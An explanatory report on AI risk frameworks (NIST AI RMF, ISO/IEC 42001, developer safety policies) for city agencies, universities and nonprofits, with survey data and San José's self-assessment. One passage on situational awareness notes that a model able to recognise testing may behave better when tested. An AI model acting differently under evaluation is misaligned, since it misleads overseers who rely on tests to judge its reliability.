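# AI safety frameworks outside the leading AI labs: what a city agency, a university or a nonprofit can do

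## What is an AI safety framework, and which kind suits an organisation that builds no AI models?

An AI safety framework is a written method for working out how artificial intelligence could do harm and deciding what to do about it. The term covers two very different kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models, which only a few companies train. An organisational risk framework is a general method that any organisation can use to manage AI, whether it builds the technology or buys it.

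Most organisations that AI affects are non-frontier organisations, such as city agencies, universities and charities. They use, buy or study AI, or feel its effects, but don't train the leading models. For them, AI means more than chatbots. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines AI broadly. It counts any engineered system that works towards set objectives by producing outputs such as forecasts, suggestions or decisions. Both ChatGPT and an old program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud can meet that definition.

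### Developers' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a frontier safety framework. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could create new risks of severe harm, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. Each area has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches Critical must have them while OpenAI is still developing it.

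A model reached the upper threshold for the first time in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's model Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps. The rating obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had also paused some internal training, held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra, and cut its training systems off from the live internet.

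Developers write these policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI last updated its text in April 2025 and still relied on it to classify Astra, but was already working on a replacement by then. Anthropic has changed its policy more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, matched each capability level to a set of required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic reworked the policy substantially in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. A charity that had modelled its own rules on the 2023 text would now be following a design that Anthropic has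 replaced.

Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, though such policies are becoming partly mandatory. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to these company policies, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to the Californian and European rules. The resulting duties fall on developers, so a city agency does not take them on by using ChatGPT.

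### The NIST framework

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or simply use AI. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after public comment on two drafts. It is non-binding (OECD, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

In the first part, NIST sets out what makes an AI system trustworthy. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and protective of privacy, and its makers and users should keep harmful bias under control. The second part, the Core, divides the method into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation's policies, division of responsibility and attitude to risk. Map means establishing what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. Measure means testing and tracking the risks mapped, and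 Manage means ranking those risks and acting on them.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. Each subcategory describes a result the organisation should reach. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) restates all 72 in plain language. The first, Govern 1.1, is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to AI. An organisation can score itself against the list, as the city of San José in California did.

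NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, and sets no equivalent of OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. Two agencies could therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. This flexibility makes the framework usable by almost anyone, but an outsider learns little about how safe a system is from knowing that an organisation follows it.

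The 2023 text is still the working version. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, which covers twelve risks, including confabulation, when a system confidently makes false statements. In April 2026 it released a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST has also released a preliminary draft on cybersecurity, which is voluntary too, but KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* suggests that regulators may come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence.

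NIST is revising the main text, partly on political instructions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The unsigned guide found no version 2.0 as of May 2026, and Saxton was still working from version 1.0 in November. Nobody outside NIST can yet tell how much of the material on harmful bias will remain, so an agency that uses the framework to look for unequal treatment of residents has good reason to keep a copy of the 2023 text.

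### ISO/IEC 42001

The other widely known organisational framework is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs itself, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The organisation must decide which of its activities the system covers, secure the backing of senior management, and assess both the risks of its AI and the effects on individuals and society. It must then audit itself, review the results and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, some of them on responsible use and dealings with suppliers, and the organisation must justify including or excluding each one.

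Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 offers a certificate, in which an outside auditor attests that the organisation meets the requirements. Another unsigned guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, therefore calls the standard NIST's "certifiable complement". The certificate covers the management system within the boundaries that the organisation chose, not the accuracy of any one chatbot. In 2025 ISO and IEC issued a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for the firms that carry out these audits. An organisation can also follow ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking a certificate, but it then loses the standard's main advantage over NIST's framework, which is free.

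### A benefits office and its chatbot

Suppose a city's benefits office wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about eligibility, and a supplier builds one on a leading company's model. The US federal government already runs a similar service. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes America.gov, a portal launched in September 2026 that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and lets people ask about public services in plain language.

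If the office adopted OpenAI's policy with only the names changed, it would first have to find out whether the model had reached High or Critical capability. That takes specialists in fields such as biology and hacking, and often a version of the model without its usual refusals, and the office has neither. If it learned of a dangerous ability anyway, it could not retrain a model on another company's servers. At most, it could change the chatbot's instructions and the documents the chatbot draws on. The last resort in a developer's policy is to stop training or withhold the model. The office can take the chatbot off its own website, but the model would still be available elsewhere.

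The copied policy would also miss the most likely harm. A claimant who gets a wrong answer about a deadline may lose a month's money, and a scale for severe harms does not include losses of that size.

The gap is narrower for some organisations, such as a university that runs an openly available model on its own machines. It can alter the model, and its computer scientists may be able to test it for some dangerous abilities, but it cannot recall the copies that others hold. An office that cannot write a frontier safety framework can still read one and ask its supplier which threshold the underlying model has reached and what restrictions followed.

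By contrast, the office can carry out NIST's four functions. It can do much of this work with an AI inventory and an impact assessment. The inventory is an internal list of the AI tools in use, with the purpose, data and responsible person for each. The impact assessment is a written review, done before launch, of whom the system could harm and how.

| Function | Subcategories | What the benefits office could do |
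|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Enter the chatbot in the inventory, name the person responsible for it, and check the law on benefits and accessibility |
| Map | 18 | Write the impact assessment: who will ask, in which languages, and what a wrong answer would cost them |
| Measure | 22 | Put real questions to the chatbot, compare its answers with those of experienced caseworkers, and log complaints |
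| Manage | 13 | Decide whether to launch, keep a telephone line to a human open, and switch the chatbot off if errors pass an agreed limit |

The office must set that limit itself, but it need not put the same effort into every tool. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cover this in a 2025 guide. *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* suggests keeping elaborate formal policies for high-impact or public-facing systems and using lighter guidelines for low-risk ones. A benefits chatbot belongs in the first group, and a tool that tidies the minutes of staff meetings probably belongs in the second.

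### The powers of an organisation that builds no models

Lists of good practice in AI safety mix measures for developers with measures for everyone else, which is a practical problem because there are so many measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database holds more than 2,200 from 47 frameworks, each labelled by who would carry it out. An organisation outside the leading AI labs can act in five roles.

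- As a user, it decides whether to adopt a tool at all, for which tasks, and when to stop.
- As a buyer, it can make its money depend on a supplier's evidence, on the handling of its data and on notice before the model changes.
- As an employer, it sets the rules for its staff and can build their AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and habits a person needs to use AI, judge its output and recognise its risks.
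- As a teacher, it can pass that literacy on to residents, students or clients, who also meet AI in places it does not control.
- As a public voice, it can publish what it has learned and argue for or against laws, within legal limits that differ for a city, a university and a charity.

An organisation's most secure power is to refuse an AI tool, because it needs nobody's consent to do so. The National Academies list doing nothing and delaying adoption as options alongside buying a commercial tool or building one in-house. An organisation's power as a buyer depends much more on its size. A small charity that pays for twenty chatbot accounts will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms or go without.

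### Situational awareness

All five powers depend on situational awareness, which is an organisation's working knowledge of where AI is used in and around it, what AI can now do, and what that changes for its work. The benefits office has it if someone there knows that caseworkers paste claimants' letters into a free chatbot at home (unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI), that the supplier replaced the underlying model last month, and that fraudsters can now produce convincing false payslips in minutes. An inventory provides only part of this knowledge, because staff seldom report tools they are not supposed to use.

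Officials who search federal guidance only for "AI" will start to miss some of it, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in new official material. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the legal definition stays the same for now and that older documents keep their wording. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since renamed, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

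Researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean an AI model's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is an AI system or that it is being tested. The two senses are connected, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. The benefits office's trial run would then make the chatbot look more reliable than claimants find it.

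## How many cities, universities and nonprofits have adopted one, and what holds the others back?

Surveys rarely measure whether organisations follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. They measure whether organisations have an AI policy, written guidance or a person in charge, and the share of respondents who say yes ranges from 7% to just over half. An organisation with neither a policy nor anyone in charge cannot have got far with NIST's Govern function, so these figures give a rough upper limit on framework adoption.

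### Cities and councils

Writing for the National League of Cities (NLC), an association of American municipalities, Jordan (2026) reports in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* that 96% of mayors are interested in AI, 10% have assigned staff to it, 9% of local governments have a formal policy, and 38% of local technology leaders think their organisations are unprepared. He gives no dates for these figures, which appear to come from three different surveys, all from 2023 or 2024.

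The 9% and the 10% match a survey by ICMA, an association of city and county managers. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* reports 635 responses from April and May 2024, most of them from local governments' chief administrators or their assistants. Of the 619 people who answered a question on steps taken, 9.0% said their organisation had set up an organisation-wide "policy or strategy" and 10.3% said it had hired or appointed someone to guide AI use. Another 69% reported none of the listed steps, which also included training and a budget line. ICMA's wording is looser than NLC's, since a strategy paper with no rules in it would count towards the 9%. Also, 41% of respondents worked for small communities of 5,000 to 24,999 people.

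The 38% figure comes from a survey by the Public Technology Institute (PTI), which trains local technology officials. PTI approached 200 executives in summer 2024 and received 55 replies, according to Route Fifty's *Less than half of local IT leaders not ready for AI* (2024), so about 21 people called their organisations unready. PTI described the sample as representative, but it had approached its own members and the students and graduates of its certification programme. They probably know more about AI than other officials, so the true share of unready governments could be higher.

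The 96% probably comes from a 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies survey of 100 mayors and city staff around the world. Planetizen (2024) reports that only 69% in that survey were exploring or testing generative AI. If this is the origin, the 96% is not specific to American mayors, and it measures interest, which a mayor can express without committing to anything.

Adoption among American cities has probably risen since 2024, but the newer evidence is thin. Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, surveyed 54 municipal officials. ICMA's *AI at the Local Level*, an article Tyler sponsored, reports that 33% have a defined AI policy or governance framework and another 30% are developing one. The 33% is about 18 officials, and Tyler has a commercial interest in showing cities as willing and careful customers. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so they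 don't show that adoption rose from 9% to 33%.

English councils report higher adoption than the towns in ICMA's sample. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), based on a survey conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, reports that 41% had a specific AI policy, a 13% increase on the association's first survey. It also reports that 49% relied on existing policies to manage AI risk, and 38% had a Senior Responsible Owner, a named official accountable for it. English councils are typically much larger than the small towns in ICMA's sample, which may explain much of the difference.

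Even careful writers can confuse what such figures count. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) cites the association's finding that 95% of councils use or explore generative AI, but later, drawing on two interviewees, gives 95% as the share of local staff who use AI.

### Universities

Between 29 September and 13 October 2025, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and three other professional associations surveyed university staff by email. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* reports that, of the 1,960 people who gave usable answers, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months and 54% knew of a policy or guidelines on such use. About nine in ten respondents worked at US institutions, and only 12% were faculty. Zoom sponsored the report, though EDUCAUSE states that the company had no influence on its content.

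The 54% is a share of people, several of whom may work at the same university, so it doesn't show how many universities have a policy. Someone who doesn't know of a policy may also have missed it. EDUCAUSE tried to find out whether policies were missing or just unknown by looking at the staff most likely to write them. Among executive leaders, 38% knew of no policy, as did 35% of technology staff and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy staff. EDUCAUSE concludes that many institutions have none. That seems right based on the answers from executives, who made up 16% of the sample, but the cybersecurity group had only about 40 people. The answers on strategy also support the conclusion, since 92% of respondents said their institution had some kind of AI strategy for work, but only 54% said it included writing policies.

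For *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, Chan (2026) checked the websites of the top 100 universities in the Times Higher Education world ranking against 20 yes-or-no features between January and May 2026. All 100 had an AI task force or committee, and 12 had an executive in charge of AI. On Chan's index, which runs from 0 to 1, North American universities averaged 0.63, European universities 0.51 and Asian universities 0.50.

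Chan looked only at pages in English and entered a "no" wherever a website didn't mention a feature. A university that keeps its rules on an internal network, or publishes them in German or Japanese, would score too low, so part of the regional gap may come from the method. Some of his definitions are also muddled. He describes an "AI community of practice" as a senior leadership role, so it's hard to know what he counted when he found one at every university. His sample of the world's 100 leading research universities is also weak evidence about community colleges.

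### Nonprofits

NTEN, which helps nonprofits with technology, and the consultancy Bridgespan surveyed 917 nonprofit leaders and staff worldwide. Their report, *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, September 2026), found that 38% of organisations have written guidance on safe and responsible AI use. It also found that 57% have yet to name a group responsible for overseeing AI, and only 8% have a formal plan for introducing it over the next year or two.

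Only 403 of the 917 respondents answered the question on written guidance, so the 38% who said yes are roughly 150 people. According to the survey invitation, NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026), anyone inside a nonprofit or foundation could take part, several colleagues could each fill in the form, most questions were optional, and respondents could enter a draw for NTEN training or a conference place. People who already care about AI are the most likely to spend 15 minutes on such a form, so 38% is probably too high for nonprofits in general.

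Other surveys give very different answers. In one covered by Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness*, 76% of nonprofits used AI but only 7% had an internal policy or guidance on it. Virtuous, a software vendor, surveyed leaders at 346 nonprofits, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far*. NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact* reports that in that survey 92% used AI and nearly half had no formal policy, so at most a little over half had one. The share of nonprofits with a policy could therefore lie almost anywhere between a tenth and a half. In both surveys, AI use was much more common than rules for it.

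### Unapproved AI use

The best figure on unapproved AI use comes from an EDUCAUSE survey, in which 56% of respondents had used AI tools for work that their institution had not provided. The questionnaire, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, shows that the question covered only who supplied the tool, not whether the institution had approved it. A lecturer who pays for her own writing assistant with her department's approval would count, and so would a registrar who pastes student records into a free chatbot. But some staff use AI without noticing, because suppliers have built it into software they already had. One respondent said it was hard to tell when a suggestion came from AI.

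Staff may look elsewhere for AI tools because their employer doesn't offer the ones they want. Among faculty, 23% said their institution provided none of the AI tools they wanted for work, compared with 10% of all respondents. Few people seem to wait for rules before using AI. Of those who hadn't used it in the previous six months, only 15 gave uncertainty about the policy as a reason.

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities in the UK between June and August 2025. Interviewees described council staff who used ChatGPT "secretly" and pasted internal case notes into it, including notes on vulnerable people. Government guidance from 2024 had told civil servants never to do so with sensitive or personal data. One interviewee said a council had over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. The researchers recruited through existing contacts and recommendations,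 so the study can't show how common any of this is.

These councils often had a policy. One interviewee called hers long-winded, full of IT jargon and "buried somewhere", and another doubted that having a policy changed what people did. Several argued that cautious leaders made matters worse, because staff who wait months for an approved tool will use an unapproved one. If they are right, a council that bans chatbots without offering an alternative has probably increased its risk. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 consultation in which only 3% of responding councils had completely banned generative AI on their devices.

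### What holds organisations back

The table compares four of the surveys that covered barriers. Their questions were mostly about using AI at all, so the answers are only indirect evidence of why organisations don't adopt a framework. For example, a town that can't afford new software could still write a one-page policy.

| Who answered | Lack of money | Lack of staff time or capacity | Lack of skills |
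|---|---|---|---|
| English councils (Local Government Association) | 62% | 52% | 56% |
| US local governments (ICMA) | 40% | not asked | 53% |
| University staff (EDUCAUSE) | 38% | 46% | 55% |
| Nonprofits (Wong and colleagues) | 27% | 34% | no figure |

The surveys had different rules for answering (ICMA allowed three choices, EDUCAUSE any number), so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. Within rows, money ranks first only for the English councils. For nonprofits, it also ranks behind the lack of clear policies, governance or strategy, which 29% named. The Tyler survey is not in the table because it counted expertise and staffing together. In that survey, 63% of municipal officials named that combined shortage and 41% named funding.

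Money matters less for getting started than for doing the work carefully. Community Rebuilders, a housing charity in Michigan with an annual budget of about $5 million, gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 60 staff through TechSoup, which helps nonprofits obtain software. The National Domestic Workers Alliance took on a more demanding project, a multilingual chatbot called Ask Aya that advises cleaners and carers on their rights. It deletes users' data after a week and hands the conversation to a human at certain points. The James Irvine Foundation gave the alliance a grant for this work, which the foundation describes as outside its normal grantmaking. Few nonprofits could do the same, since 69% of respondents to the NTEN and Bridgespan survey reported no AI funding of any kind.

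Councils struggle to make the case for the money. AI usually saves staff hours, which a finance department can't take out of a budget. One of Lyu's interviewees said a return on investment was really hard to prove, and that a public authority couldn't be seen to spend money for the sake of it. At universities, only 13% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution was tracking the return on its AI tools.

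**Staff time** is a separate problem, because a free framework still takes hours to read and apply. Lul Tesfai, the Irvine Foundation's director of program development, told Wong and colleagues that grantees serving people directly go from crisis to crisis and have said they lack the time to work out what to do about AI. The foundation now keeps lists of toolkits, guides and funding so that each charity doesn't have to search alone, but someone must still check the charity's own tools, and check them again when they change. A consultant in the UK interviews complained that a new model can upset a policy written the week before.

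**Missing expertise** ranks high among the obstacles in every survey that reported on it. In the UK, 2% of local public sector staff had a background in digital work or data, against 6% across the public sector, according to official figures that Lyu and colleagues quote. In services for children with special educational needs, which they studied closely, staff described teaching themselves or copying colleagues. The decisions there can be serious. A social worker at one council used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. She noticed because she read it through, and an interviewee said that the person might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

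Some parts of a framework require more expertise than others. Listing the tools in use and naming a person responsible, as under NIST's Govern function, takes persistence more than technical knowledge. The Measure function is harder because somebody has to design a fair test of a chatbot and understand the results. An organisation without specialists can therefore start with the list and the responsible person, and get outside help with testing.

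**Decentralised authority** is mainly a problem for universities, where departments and central offices make many of their own rules. EDUCAUSE asked who could decide on AI policies for work and allowed several answers. Respondents most often named institution-wide leadership (59%), followed by the IT department (53%), an AI governance committee (38%), a data governance committee (29%) and their own unit (17%). In their comments, staff complained that IT and human resources failed to coordinate and that their students were subject to many different policies at once. Chan's results fit this pattern, as every university had a committee and 12 had an executive in charge.

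Letting each unit set its own rules has some merit. Jordan points out that a transport department using image recognition to find potholes faces different questions from a communications team that translates with a chatbot. A single rule would probably be too strict for one and too loose for the other. Problems arise when nobody has the authority to set minimum rules for everyone, such as which data must never go into an outside tool.

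**Staff turnover** is the barrier with the weakest evidence. Neither ICMA nor EDUCAUSE included it in their lists of possible barriers. Lyu's interviewees described councils struggling to recruit and keep AI specialists because private companies can often pay far more. EDUCAUSE's workforce report (2026) links staffing shortages and budget pressure to poor retention in universities. In PTI's survey, 11% of local technology executives had a single person coordinating AI and 63% had nobody, according to American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024). If a city's only coordinator leaves, it may lose its only knowledge of which AI tools it uses and why it approved them. A written AI inventory is an inexpensive safeguard, provided that someone else knows where it is.

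**Poor data** holds organisations back because it makes AI tools worse and harder to check. An office that hasn't recorded applicants' languages, for example, can't find out whether its chatbot serves speakers of some languages badly. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 data-related obstacles in government, including records scattered across separate systems and weak rules on who may share them. The list draws on a review of 43 studies and consultation with 21 experts, but the paper doesn't measure how often each obstacle occurs. Many small nonprofits in a survey covered by Faunalytics lacked even basic data infrastructure.

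Mobile Pathways, an immigration charity with a budget of about $1 million, built a tool called Pathfinder that lets vetted legal aid workers enter an immigrant's government-issued identification number and receive a summary of the person's case. The charity could build this on a small budget partly because the government had already collected the records, made them public and filed them under one number per person. A homelessness charity whose case notes are spread across several spreadsheets and a filing cabinet would have to organize them first.

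## What happens when an organisation works through a framework?

The City of San José in California graded itself on all 72 subcategories of NIST's framework and published the results. The report is undated, but the city probably wrote it in the second half of 2023, within a year of the framework's release. It refers to a strategic plan for 2023–2024 and to future budget requests for 2024–2025, and the online library Digital Government Hub lists it as City of San José (2023).

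### San José's grades

San José already had an AI programme by then. An official in the IT department was in charge of AI governance, supported by a working group and an advisory task force. Staff reviewed every technology purchase, analysed the risks of each proposal and wrote an impact assessment for those of medium or high risk. The city also published an algorithm register, a list of the AI systems it uses. The city used the framework to "sanity check" this programme, so a town starting from nothing would probably find the exercise harder.

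On the scale of 1 to 4, a 1 meant that the city had taken no action yet, a 2 that it was setting up a practice, a 3 that the practice was fully working, and a 4 that the city was also constantly improving it. Map averaged 2.8, Govern and Manage 2.3 each, and Measure 1.7. Weighted by the number of subcategories in each function, the overall average is only about 2.2, even though the city had done more than most.

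Measure came last partly because many of its 22 subcategories concern the technical development of AI models, and San José buys most of its AI. A city that licenses a translation tool can't document how the supplier chose the training data. The score was also low because San José lacked full procedures for things a buyer can do, such as stress-testing a system, recording its errors, checking whether its performance drifts, and retiring it.

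The average of 1.7 therefore mixes work that was never the city's job with work the city hadn't done. NIST doesn't expect every organisation to pursue every subcategory, and San José graded them all only for the sake of completeness. Another buyer would learn more by marking the items meant for developers "not applicable" and averaging the rest.

The grades also have two general limits. City staff graded their own programme, and the published account includes no outside check. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the grades cover procedures rather than how well any one system works.

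San José reviewed its grades and found four gaps: no formal citywide AI policy, too little staff education, no formal way for users to give feedback on a system, and no comprehensive procedures for evaluating systems in use.

The city called the framework "a great tool" but found the exercise "overly tedious and time-consuming". Many subcategories seemed redundant. For example, staff entered virtually the same grade and comments for Measure 1.1 and Measure 2.2. The city found other subcategories too abstract. Map 2.3 lists many things to document over a system's life, and the city thought only a very mature programme could manage them all. It asked NIST for a shorter set that practitioners could use every day.

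### What the city did next

Some of San José's best-known measures came before the self-assessment. The city began its register in January 2023, the month NIST released the framework, and its review process was also already running. The four remedies were part of the city's existing strategic plan. The self-assessment may have refined the plan or helped to justify its budget, but it wasn't the source of the whole programme.

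The clearest step San José took afterwards was its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), in effect since 28 June 2024. Until then, staff had relied on the *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023). The policy added principles, a stated purpose, named roles and the city manager's signature, which were most of the things the self-assessment had found missing in the city's documentation. The chief information officer has overall responsibility, the digital privacy officer coordinates reviews, and the information security officer oversees security.

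Under the policy, staff must put an AI system through an AI Review, and the department overseeing the purchase must obtain technical documents from the supplier, usually a fact sheet on the system's training data, performance and known weaknesses. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies unrelated to the research institute GovAI, shares such documents among buyers. The city's *AI Handbook* (2024) explains the review process to staff.

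The policy also bans staff from using AI for covert or real-time biometric identification, reading emotions from faces, social scoring, manipulating people, or fully automated decisions that substantially affect someone's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. Anyone who learns that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours. If a system stops producing a positive outcome, the city must stop using it, unless the chief information officer grants an exception or approves a gradual withdrawal. Breaches can lead to dismissal.

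Three days after the policy took effect, the city updated its *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024), which adapts NIST's framework and a NIST guide to computer security incidents. The plan sets out what a response team does at each stage, from preparation and detection to containment and recovery.

In 2025, ABC News reported in *ChatGPT helps write this mayor's speeches* that San José planned to train 1,000 of its nearly 7,000 workers and had bought 89 ChatGPT accounts at $400 each. About 1,000 workers had finished the course by June 2026, according to Hoodline's *San José Turns City Hall Into AI Boot Camp* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relies on the city's own account.

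Progress on evaluation is harder to judge. The city's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) reports 97% accuracy in spotting potholes and 88% for trash or debris. A single accuracy percentage doesn't separate missed potholes from false alarms, and a road crew needs to know about both.

| Gap in the self-assessment | What the city did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Citywide policy | Adopted one in June 2024 | Whether staff follow it |
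| Staff education | Trained about 1,000 people by June 2026 | Roughly six in seven employees |
| Feedback from users | Required reports of harm within 24 hours | Faults that annoy people without harming them |
| Evaluation | Set rules for retiring systems and published results from a pilot | Whether Measure has risen above 1.7 |

San José doesn't appear to have published a second set of grades, so outsiders can't tell how far the averages have moved. But it has turned its experience into a guide for others. Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025) describes the guide's templates for roles, reviews, impact assessments and tenders, all designed to fit the NIST framework.

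### What a review looks like

The City of San José's public register, *AI Reviews & Inventory*, shows how the city's reviews work in practice. In September 2025, it described four systems in detail and others, such as licence plate readers and a gunshot detection pilot, more briefly.

One of the four is a Google tool that translates messages between residents and the city's non-emergency helpline. The supplier's fact sheet gives BLEU scores, which rate a machine translation by its similarity to a human one. Translation from English to Vietnamese scored 74, and from Vietnamese to English it scored 34. Google warns against comparing BLEU scores between languages, so the gap may look larger than it is. The city still treated the gap as a weakness. It approved the tool because staff could correct and retrain it, and recommended improving the Vietnamese translation.

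Another is a system that turns traffic lights green for approaching buses. City staff tested it by riding the buses and comparing its predicted arrival times with the real ones. This kind of test needs no knowledge of machine learning, and a small organisation could copy it. If the system fails, staff can turn it off, and the buses wait at the lights as they did before.

The impact assessments vary in quality because some of the staff who fill them in think further ahead than others. When asked what could go wrong with the translation tool, staff wrote that there could be "some angry residents". They were also asked how people would know that they were dealing with a machine, and answered that residents wouldn't notice because the translation was seamless. This answer treated not telling residents as a strength. The city does tell residents that a machine is translating when it uses a separate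 tool for council meetings.

The September 2025 register didn't list ChatGPT, although staff already had accounts. The self-assessment had described the register as covering systems that affect the public, which may explain the omission. But a chatbot that helps an official draft a grant application or a letter can affect the public too. To track such use, the city instead asks each employee to report each type once, under its *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025). By October 2025 it was planning a tender for a generative AI platform for all 7,000 employees, according to its *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025).

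City staff have also sought protection from AI through their unions. In October 2026, San José reached a tentative contract with two unions representing up to 4,500 workers, and KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal* reports that it includes AI safeguards. The city could not hire, fire, promote or discipline anyone based on AI output alone, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機*. The city's 2024 policy already banned some fully automated decisions, but the city can change its own policy more easily than a union contract.

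### Large universities

A large university would struggle to grade itself in the same way because its authority is scattered. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examined roughly 400 public policies, web pages and guides from 50 flagship universities, the leading public university in each US state. He collected them in January 2025 and updated the collection that August.

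All 50 universities let instructors decide whether students may use AI in a course, and 44 offered sample wording for the syllabus. Universities handled data and tools more centrally, with 46 giving guidance on which data people may enter or which tools they may use. Of these, 39 recommended approved tools and seven required them in certain settings. Only 17 universities mentioned AI in their academic integrity codes, and the rest relied on older rules against unauthorised help.

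Individual universities add rules for risky uses. The University of California, Berkeley asks for extra consultation before "highly consequential" automated decisions. The University of Minnesota limits the use of AI with private data. The University of Georgia's graduate school restricts AI in theses unless the student has explicit approval. A doctoral student who also teaches may therefore have to check the graduate school's rules for her thesis and the IT office's rules for her data, and set her own rules for her students.

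In NIST's terms, the central offices handle much of Govern and Manage, and each instructor does a small version of Map by deciding what AI is for in a course. Little in LaFrance's findings corresponds to Measure. The main exception is guidance on software meant to detect AI-written essays. Several universities warn instructors that they need evidence beyond the software's result to justify a misconduct finding.

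Some universities argue against a general AI policy. The University of Idaho, for example, recommends maintaining guidance instead of a specific policy on AI. An office can update guidance on a web page faster than a faculty senate can amend a code, but guidance is harder to enforce.

The similarity among the 50 universities is weak evidence that their arrangement works because, as LaFrance notes, organisations under the same pressures tend to adopt similar structures. He also studied published documents, so his results don't show whether anyone follows them. The universities are large flagships, with a median of about 24,700 undergraduates, and a small college may have no teaching centre to write sample syllabus wording.

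### Illustration: a nonprofit with 20 staff

This example uses an invented nonprofit and assumed times. The nonprofit has 20 staff, helps people facing eviction, and keeps case notes that include clients' names, incomes, health problems and sometimes reports of violence at home.

If the charity's operations manager works through the whole NIST framework and spends half an hour on each of the 72 subcategories, reading it, agreeing on a grade and writing down the reason, the work takes 36 hours. Govern takes 9.5 hours, Map 9, Measure 11 and Manage 6.5. Measure takes the longest, though San José, a much larger buyer, found that many of the items in that function didn't fit it. If the director and a caseworker join in throughout, the total rises to 108 hours of staff time. The charity then still has to fix any problems the grading reveals.

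A reduced version of the framework has six parts. Wong and colleagues also recommend five of them to nonprofits: listing where AI is already used, making one person responsible for each action, setting rules for sensitive data and for human review, and collecting feedback from staff. The sixth, on AI agents, draws on a small city's policy.

| Part | NIST function | What the charity loses by stopping there |
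|---|---|---|
| A named person | Govern | A second opinion, since the person who approves a tool also checks it |
| An AI inventory | Govern and the start of Map | A full impact assessment that includes clients' views |
| A list of data that staff may not enter | Govern and Manage | Any way of detecting that someone has broken the rule |
| Human review of anything that affects a client | Manage | A figure for how often reviewers miss mistakes |
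| Limited permissions for AI agents | Manage | Tests of how an agent reacts to misleading instructions |
| A way to report errors | Measure and Manage | Knowledge of errors that nobody notices |

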